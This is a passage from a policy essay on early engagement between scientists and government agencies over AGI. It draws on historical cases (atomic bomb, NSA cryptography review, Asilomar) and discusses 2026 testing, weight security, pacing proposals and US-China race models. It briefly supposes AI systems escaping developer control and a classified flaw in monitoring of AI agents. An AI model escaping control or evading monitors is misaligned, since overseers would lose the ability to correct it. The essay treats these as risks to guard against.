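The NSA had more influence through research grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, agreed to show the NSA proposals on cryptography, but refused to accept a negative review without reasons. Three years later the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and invited them to apply to it for funding instead. The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's award required him to submit any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this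 wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

The Encryption Compendium explains that the NSA asked Congress for power to limit publication but didn't get it. The agency then turned to voluntary review. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, which also included the NSA's chief lawyer, rejected a compulsory system and proposed a voluntary trial. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, and was free to ignore the result. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

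By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* nevertheless judged that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation. The NSA was also dissatisfied, mainly because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would get past the system. Critics objected that any competent mathematician in the right specialty could do this research and that many of them lived abroad, an argument The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* made in 1981.

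In the 1990s the conflict shifted from research papers to commercial products. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Software companies could generally export only weak versions, with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible keys of that length, and in 1995 a researcher in France tried enough of them in eight days to break the encryption on a web session. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had also used the export rules to restrict talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

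ACM (1994), a report from the main professional body for computing, examines a compromise that the White House offered in April 1993. Telephones would contain a strong encryption chip called Clipper, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a telephone that the US government could tap, and civil liberties groups didn't trust the safeguards. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Hardly anyone bought Clipper telephones. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the export rules substantially in 2000.

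### Biologists and the NIH

The biologists had a gentler experience. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford worked out how to join DNA from different species. He planned to use genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals, but a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if they got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he stopped. But by the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked.

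Alarmed colleagues wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published an open letter calling for scientists to pause the riskiest experiments, for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and for an international conference to assess the dangers. They got all three. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, although many scientists had protested against it.

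In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists to report on the meeting. They decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory accidents and excluded biological weapons, which made agreement easier but left others to deal with the worst possible use of the technology.

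The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They set a physical and a biological safety level for each type of experiment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. The biological level specified how weak the bacteria had to be. At the middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to test this survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

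Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law, because it funded most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke them. But the experiment that worried scientists in 1973 also attracted investors, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts, and for companies that took no federal money, following the guidelines was voluntary.

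Experience soon suggested that the dangers were small. The NIH was slow to respond at first because the guidelines allowed for amendment but set out no clear process for it. A proposal to loosen them could therefore look like an attempt to break them. The NIH then relaxed the guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s, and other industrial countries did much the same. The pause and the guidelines together probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

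### How the cases compare

| Effect of early contact | Atomic bomb | Cryptography | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it speed the technology up? | Probably a little | No, it delayed strong products | No, it caused a short delay |
| Did it improve safety? | Little sign of it | Mostly the reverse | Perhaps, but the danger proved small |
| Did scientists keep a say? | Not over the bomb's use | Yes, over publication | Yes, over the rules |
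| Did secrecy follow? | Yes, on a vast scale | Only in part | No |

The effect on the speed of development depended largely on what the scientists asked for. Szilard wanted a weapons programme before Germany had one, and Berg wanted a pause. Szilard's request may also have had unwanted side effects. Ord thinks signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one, and that the scientists' work helped the Soviet Union, whose spies copied much of it.

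None of the cases offers strong evidence that bringing in the state makes a technology safer. Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project on average, according to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, but that project was far behind for other reasons. The NSA's restrictions left foreign users, and often American ones, with encryption that was easy to break. Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that too much secrecy could harm national security, because businesses needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage. Nobody can tell whether the genetic engineering guidelines prevented an accident, since the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. The guidelines did reassure the public, which Berg later thought had helped the technology succeed.

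The biologists kept their influence because the NIH needed their expertise and couldn't get it elsewhere. The NIH also shared their interest in letting the research continue and asked scientists to help write the rules. By 1945, the hardest scientific problems of the bomb had been solved, so Groves needed Szilard much less. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the atomic scientists failed to influence decisions. Langosco accepts that people who want influence must understand the institutions they deal with, but isn't fully convinced that they must become the decision-makers themselves. Asilomar supports that doubt, since Berg got what he asked for without running an agency.

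Scientists were responsible for some of the secrecy. Szilard began it years before Groves arrived, and in 1940 he persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what became the plutonium route to a bomb. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Cryptographers kept their field mostly open because universities supported them, they had a constitutional right to free speech, and there was no war to justify stronger measures.

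### How far do they carry over to AI?

Nuclear analogies dominate discussion of AI policy, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are steering policy off course. She finds one of them partly useful because it shows the danger of leaving so much to one person. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launch kills people directly, while a released model does harm later, when some of its many users misuse it. This matters for anyone who wants to copy Szilard, because persuading Truman would have been enough in 1945, but no official decides how everyone uses an AI model once it is public.

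Gibbons also criticises the habit of calling AI development a new Manhattan Project, and wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for gaining that time, because its purpose was to build an atomic bomb before an enemy did.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and gives a more favourable assessment. Hatz accepts that the technologies differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can still supply useful concepts, show what won't work, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Ord, for example, uses the comparison to show what won't work. Even the security at Los Alamos failed to keep the Soviet Union far behind, so he warns against putting off AI safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive in the hope that a secure lead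 will provide enough time.

The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is that private companies had already built a huge AI industry before governments became closely involved. The Manhattan Project was expensive because the state had to create an industry from almost nothing. At its peak in 1944, it cost about 0.4% of American GDP. Four technology companies invested $410 billion in 2025, equal to more than 1% of American GDP, although not all of it went on AI or was spent in the United States. A South China Morning Post commentary on the Energy Department's Genesis Mission says Washington has gone from an owner in the 1940s to a "mere tenant" of private firms.

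A frontier developer owns its models and can refuse an official's terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But individual scientists who disagree with a deal between their company and the military don't own the models, and they may have little more influence than Szilard and the other Chicago petitioners had.

The cryptography case is closer to AI, because it also involved software, a security agency and, by the 1990s, a large market. Commercial demand helped defeat the Clipper chip and the export rules. People could also copy encryption software, so the government had no practical way to recall it. The most capable AI models, by contrast, mostly run in their developers' data centres, so officials can cut off access with a letter to one company.

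Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would work outside cryptography, which had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood the subject. AI research as a whole is very different. Frontier research is more similar because a handful of companies do most of it. The cryptographic weaknesses that some of them reported to the NSA in 2026 also resemble the "blockbuster" the agency had worried about. But no agency understands most other dangers from AI as well as the NSA understands cryptography.

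Asilomar is the most attractive precedent, but AGI development lacks two things that made it work. The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the research, and no government funder has that leverage over frontier developers. The biologists could also relax their rules as evidence accumulated, because a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was safe in 1976 was still safe in 1980. An AI model passing its tests is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may have abilities the tests never covered.

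People also remember cases selectively. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains that people usually choose historical analogies with comforting endings. All three of these cases have one, at least so far: no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, strong encryption became ordinary, and no one has traced an epidemic to genetic engineering. If one had ended in catastrophe, the same early contacts between scientists and officials might look much worse.

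## What could engaging agencies early achieve?

Szilard tried to influence the use of a bomb that the Army already controlled, but the biologists of the 1970s got involved before the rules existed and helped write them. This difference in timing bears on the hardest objection to early engagement, that inviting governments changes nothing if they will get involved with AGI anyway. Involvement can take more than one form, and officials who are bound to act still have to decide which agency leads, whom it hires, what it tests for and what it can forbid. Some of these decisions stay open until very late, as the length of early access did in the June order on model testing.

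Early contact should make the most difference on problems that may otherwise have no agency working on them, such as an AI that escapes human control, or AI that does AI research. No agency has as strong a reason to worry about these problems as the NSA has to worry about hacking, which is part of its job. The NSA would have tested models for hacking skills whoever had talked to it. On subjects like that, officials will probably end up with much the same policies whenever they start, because they face the same pressures.

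### Knowing too little or acting too late

Officials who start early can change a lot, but they don't yet know what needs changing. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) called this the "dilemma of control", now also known as the Collingridge dilemma. People rarely know a technology's harmful effects while they can still change the technology. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car treated dust from untarred roads as a leading problem. By the time traffic deaths and pollution were obvious, whole cities depended on cars. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem and preferred decisions that people could easily correct once they learned more.

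Government agencies go through a similar change. A new testing office has few staff and no established practices, so one good recruit or well-designed test can shape its work for years. But at that stage nobody can be sure the test measures the right danger. Later the evidence is better, but by then the agency has budgets, contracts and thresholds to defend, and the companies have lobbyists with fixed positions.

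AI doesn't fit the dilemma perfectly. Officials can learn a good deal by testing existing models, so early contact also reduces their ignorance. And some late interventions are easy, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and it is hard to repeal a law once an industry has adapted to it. The dilemma is therefore most serious for steps that people can't undo.

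Whether 2026 still counts as early depends on the subject. The NSA already has a threshold and classified tests for hacking, so anyone who wants to influence those has to change an existing policy. Rules for AI that builds its own successors are much less settled.

### Officials who understand the technology

The US government has been slow to adopt AI, which means many officials have had little practice judging what it can do. By early 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed between 2023 and 2024. But the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, even though its share of federal spending on information technology has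 historically been less than half.

Security agencies have moved quickly since then, as the NSA's use of Mythos shows. Other agencies are held back by problems that usually take longer than a year or two to fix. They struggle to hire technical staff, their procedures for buying software are slow, their data is kept in old and incompatible systems, and their officials get little reward for trying something new.

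A constant delay can also matter more as AI improves. Suppose that models double in ability every year, by some measure, and an agency is always one year behind. If the companies' models score 2, 4 and 8 over three years, the agency's models score 1, 2 and 4, so the gap grows from 1 to 4.

Officials who use good models at work can check a company's claims against their own experience. They may also need AI to do their jobs, such as auditing other AI systems or finding flaws in government software before an attacker does. An agency that starts early can train its staff and make its first mistakes on unimportant tasks, while one that waits for a crisis may install powerful systems within weeks and skip much of the testing.

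But adoption can also weaken oversight, because an agency that can't work without a company's model is badly placed to regulate that company. And someone can use a chatbot every day without learning much about how a future system might escape control. So adoption helps most when an agency also hires people who can test models independently.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares elected officials, for their slowness, to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, is more hopeful. Its page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects warnings from American politicians of both parties, one of whom called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats" of the present. The page identifies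 a lack of understanding as the main obstacle and concludes that now is the right time to alert officials. But if so many politicians have already heard the warnings, another general one won't add much. They probably have more use for someone who can explain what a particular test shows or whether a bill would work.

It also matters who does the explaining. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, October 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies, who were becoming a "monumental political liability". Steven Cohen of Columbia University wants "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Academics and non-profit groups would help provide this by engaging early, whereas officials who heard only from developers would mostly learn the developers' view.

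### Secret tests and stolen weights

A company can't easily tell whether its model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, because the people who know what would be useful may not be free to tell it. An agency can test the model itself, or give the company a list of warning signs that doesn't reveal the secrets behind them. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after warheads, took the second approach in 2025. They built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. Those tests don't show how well the filter would stop a determined expert, but the company could hardly have built it alone.

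This benefit is largest where governments have decades of secret experience, as with nuclear weapons and code-breaking. It is smallest for loss of control over AI. No agency has classified records of AI systems escaping, so government testers would have to learn about this risk much as everyone else does.

Agencies can also help protect a model's weights from foreign spies. They may know which companies a foreign service is targeting and what methods it uses, and they can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. There is no public evidence that the NSA's work with developers has prevented a theft, but a success would probably stay secret.

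The companies evidently think their defences need work. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights, and that the company said no incident had prompted the delay. Companies can install better locks and tighten access rules without a government's help, so an agency mainly adds intelligence about the attackers.

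### Fewer dangerous projects

The sum that makes DARPA's long shots worthwhile also works for disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty independent projects could each build a dangerous AI, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If governments limit the number of projects to five, the chance falls to about 10%. Having fewer projects also means fewer people could deliberately misuse an AGI.

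States have tools for limiting the spread of AGI that private groups lack. They can restrict exports of advanced chips, block foreign companies from renting computers in other countries, and punish theft. In his November essay, which Stanton summarises, Amodei asks for the first two against China, along with strong security for model weights and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of the bomb even though they were enemies. But reactors and uranium are easier to count than copies of a computer file, and controls would fail if someone found a way to build AGI with much less computing power.

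The benefit also depends on how the remaining projects behave. If competition between states made the last five hurry, and each then had an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34%, slightly higher than with twenty careful projects. Someone who asks a government to limit the number of projects therefore needs some reason to think those that remain won't become much more reckless.

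### Slowing down together

The benefit that frontier developers have publicly requested most is the power to make all of them slow down at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They leave open when anyone should use these tools.

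A simple game shows why each company might want a rule that binds it. Two companies can each wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, or go straight ahead. The invented figures show how good each outcome is for one of them:

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains one point by going ahead. The rival faces the same choice, so both go ahead and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited. A penalty of more than one point for going ahead would make waiting the better choice. If a regulator catches only some offenders, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1. With a penalty of 4, for example, the regulator must catch more than a quarter of them. A government therefore needs inspectors as well as a law, and inspectors take time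 to find and train.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, doubts that the companies are trapped in this way. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks challenged them by saying they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. He is partly right, because Anthropic has since delayed one model and adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model for research to improve later ones. But Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

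### What the developers want in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The leaders of several rivals supported the idea, and at the end of the month the companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also restrict the use of new models to build better ones and limit how fast the whole industry advances. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

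Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a law because a single unsafe company could endanger everyone, even if most others operate safely.

Other companies made related requests on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and a requirement that developers prove their safeguards before each new step. VandeHei and Allen also note that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

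A confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress asked for much less. Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, gives its main terms, which differ from those in Amodei's later essay:

| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Agencies, or organisations they license |
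| What officials can stop | A model's release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The government, by a defined procedure |
| When | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |

Under the bill, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

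### Self-serving or too weak?

Critics attacked the two proposals from opposite sides. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and startups can't. He is right about costs, since a $10 million annual bill would hardly matter to a company worth $900 billion but would ruin a startup with $5 million in revenue. Sacks also says the plan can't work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves, but that depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's principles are about frontier models, so most startups would escape them unless Congress counted every customised version as a new frontier model. The scope may grow, though, because some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download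 and alter.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, which gives it a stake in the outcome even if its concern is genuine. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason to have someone else write the rule's details, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be bad for the public.

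Safety groups thought the leaked bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators and override some state AI laws, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that without standards, evaluators will compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the leaked bill would require a court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it.

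After the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but the hearings that protect companies from arbitrary orders also delay justified ones. "Imminent" is a particularly awkward test for AGI, because the danger might not look imminent until it was too late to go to court. Hashim does credit the bill with better provisions on company security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act's.

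TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies". The company then promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Amodei also answers some of the other criticisms in his November essay, but an essay commits the company to less than a bill does, so the company's next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

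Sacks and the safety groups could both be right, since a law can burden small companies and still fail to restrain large ones. For years, Anthropic argued that a leading developer would gain influence in Washington and could use it to promote strong safety policy. The leaked bill suggests that a company may also use that influence to protect itself, which is a reason for people without a product to sell to talk to officials early too.

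### What can wait

Secret testing requires early contact with agencies because the preparations are slow. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, so a company or research group that applied for one after a frightening discovery could miss several generations of models. Protection against theft is also urgent, because better security next year can't recover weights stolen this year. Nor can it recover chips that have already reached a reckless developer.

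General understanding takes years to build, but agencies can partly make up for a late start. Outside experts could form emergency teams now, agree on how they would work, and join an agency when it needs them. They would be a poor substitute for experienced staff, though, because they wouldn't know how the agency makes decisions or whom to persuade.

The power to slow every developer may be needed last, but it would take a long time to create because inspectors need training and Congress is slow. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Cohen told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto new regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. People who want a law creating this power therefore have reason to start now, even if they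 don't want anyone to use it for years.

Setting the exact numbers can wait, and probably should, because nobody has good evidence that 60 or 90 days is the right delay. Collingridge would advise giving an agency a power it can adjust, with public reasons and a right of appeal, and letting it set the numbers as it learns. The leaked bill does nearly the opposite. Hashim notes that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Since the bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI, only another act of Congress could make the rules stronger.

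## Could engaging agencies early be harmful, useless or misdirected?

Anyone who warns officials about AGI has to explain why it would be so powerful, and officials may respond more to the power than to the warning. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He also wonders whether people will avoid destroying themselves along the way. An official who believed all this could easily decide that the safest course was to build superintelligence before China did.

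### Two countries in a race

James Miller described this danger in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, which *Elites and AI* quotes at length. He assumed that the first country with an obedient superhuman AI could immediately shut down its rivals' AI projects. In his scenario, the United States and China can each develop AI quickly or slowly, and going slowly makes a catastrophe less likely. They might agree to go slowly, but a country that expects the other to keep the agreement can gain by cheating, and one that expects the other to cheat has to hurry too.

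The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. AI companies deciding whether to wait before using a new model have the same problem. But a government can penalise a company that goes ahead, while no higher authority can penalise the United States or China.

Miller didn't put numbers on these choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives formulas for a race in which one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. In the illustrative figures below, being first is worth 12 points and being second is worth 2, because the second country can still use AGI once it exists. Countries that move at the same pace have an equal chance of being first, while a country that hurries alone has an 80%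 chance. If either hurries, both lose 1 point for the extra danger of a hasty AGI.

| US result, Chinese result | China goes slowly | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| US goes slowly | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| US goes fast | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

If both go slowly, each can expect:

(0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 2) = 7

If the United States hurries alone, it can expect:

(0.8 × 12) + (0.2 × 2) − 1 = 9

The United States does better by hurrying whether China goes slowly (9 instead of 7) or hurries (6 instead of 3). China is in the same position, so both hurry and get 6.

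The result changes if the danger lowers each country's score by 4 points instead of 1. Going slowly together is still worth 7, but hurrying alone now brings only 6, so neither country gains by hurrying if its rival goes slowly. Each still needs to trust the other, because a country that goes slowly while its rival hurries gets 0, when it could get 3 by hurrying too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

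Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%. The temptation to cheat is this extra chance multiplied by the difference between first and second place:

0.3 × (12 − 2) = 3

The temptation to race disappears when the danger exceeds 3 points. Officials act on their own estimates of the danger and the prize, and a warning about AGI can change both. Suppose a briefing persuades officials in both countries that the danger is 4 rather than 1, but also that being first is worth 20 rather than 12. The temptation rises to 0.3 × 18 = 5.4, which is still more than the danger, so they keep racing. A briefing is less likely to backfire if it concentrates on dangers that would also hit the winner.

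Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who believe AI would give a decisive military advantage should already see the danger as large, because if China believed it too, it would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version of the argument, suggests that a superintelligence might use cyberattacks to disable nuclear deterrents. In extreme circumstances China might strike first, a possibility that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* also raises. Katzke and Futerman add that a race could lead to loss of control over the AI and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is achievable.

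The RAND model also gives a reason to start early. In another version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it every round until AGI arrives. Going slowly can then be the better choice if it earns more in the meantime, for example because customers prefer safer products. With the figures in the table, it has to earn about 0.2 points more per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 2 points more when the chance is 50%. So countries should find it easier to agree on restraint while AGI still seems some way off. However, the model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which is least likely at that stage.

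### Hanson's objection to the race

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". He was replying to Miller's *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter about a company that tries to build AGI, though *Elites and AI* quotes him soon after the passage on the race. Hanson objected to the idea that a single company would develop the whole system at once and remake the world overnight. In Muehlhauser's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Hanson says he expects an industry of many firms, each making small improvements to small parts.

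The objection also applies to the race between countries, because Miller assumes that the winner could stop its rivals before they caught up. In his review of Miller's book, *Singularity Rising*, Hanson similarly says he doesn't see how one AI with human-level ability could become more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. Miller had explained this doubt in the book by comparing such an AI to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen, on a private island, somehow invent better weapons than all the world's defence contractors.

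If Hanson is right, second place is worth much more. Raising its value from 2 points to 9 reduces the temptation to cheat to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. That is slightly less than even the smaller danger of 1, so there is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that his chapter's analysis is worthless if an AI is unlikely enough to make a sudden leap in intelligence by repeatedly improving its own code, and that past technologies favour Hanson's view. But he thought there was a significant chance of such a leap. So far AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies competing closely and Chinese models not far behind. But AI developers now warn that automated AI research could make progress much faster, and a country that expected this soon would have Miller's reasons to hurry.

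### Drawing attention to a dangerous idea

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a related danger that Bostrom calls an attention hazard, a risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even if the idea is already public. An attacker has countless ways to do harm and has to work out which are the most promising. Defenders who talk mostly about viruses, for example, may show an attacker that viruses are worth pursuing.

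Officials already know about AGI in general, so the danger now comes mostly from sharing specific details. A careful study of how AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence might help a government protect its weapons, but it could also give that government, or another one, a plan for defeating a rival's deterrent.

But silence isn't always safer. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that it must be valuable. Soviet physicists drew this inference from the secrecy of their American colleagues in the 1940s.

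Bostrom also gives a reason for a leading country to slow down. If it can keep only about one generation of a weapon secret from its rivals, developing new generations faster doesn't change its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a country may want to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. Officials who care only about beating China might accept this argument, since it doesn't depend on their trusting anyone.

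States sometimes give up weapons they know are powerful. *Elites and AI* quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who says the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons after officials realised that they were very hard to develop but easy to copy, and could reach terrorists or hostile states. AGI may be similar, since a thief can copy a finished model. But the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme, so American restraint did not end the danger.

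### Speed and secrecy

The US military has already decided it is in a race. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

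The strategy doesn't mention AGI and mainly concerns using commercial models quickly. Hegseth evidently didn't need a warning about AGI to start racing, so warnings may do less additional harm than critics fear. But a warning now would go to a department whose leader has already ranked speed above alignment. DARPA, which is part of the department, also funds AI safety research, so someone with a safety concern would probably do better to start there than with the officials responsible for getting models to the troops.

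Secrecy can do harm even when an agency takes the danger seriously. Suppose an outside researcher finds a flaw in a common method of monitoring AI agents, and a security agency classifies the finding. Companies and hospitals without clearances might keep using the method, and other researchers couldn't check whether the agency's fix worked. Outsiders already can't judge the quality of the NSA's classified model tests.

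Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a state body can test models and still publish much of what it learns. Some secrecy is reasonable when publication would help an attacker, but a researcher can ask before sharing anything who will be able to read the results. (Government control of AGI would also concentrate power, which is a separate objection.)

The fear of a race would be much better supported if records showed that briefings from safety advocates had led officials to start or enlarge an AGI programme. The public record since 2025 contains a lot of racing language but little sign that such briefings caused it. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research is some evidence against the fear, although the agency had an unusually strong interest in that subject.

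### Too slow, too divided or not listening

Other critics think engagement will achieve nothing because governments can't keep up. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It questions why legislators would pass much stricter rules in less than a year.

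The timing is a serious problem for anyone who wants a new law, but it matters less for agencies that already have legal powers, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed. However, the government had not explained in advance how it would decide such cases. Early contact could help most with this kind of preparation, because slow legislatures and hasty agencies both benefit from planning before a crisis.

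Division within government may be harder to fix. A commenter on *Elites and AI* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who found the politicians he had met thoughtful and well-meaning but thought they spent 90% of their effort fighting the other party. Parts of the government can also work against each other, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026.

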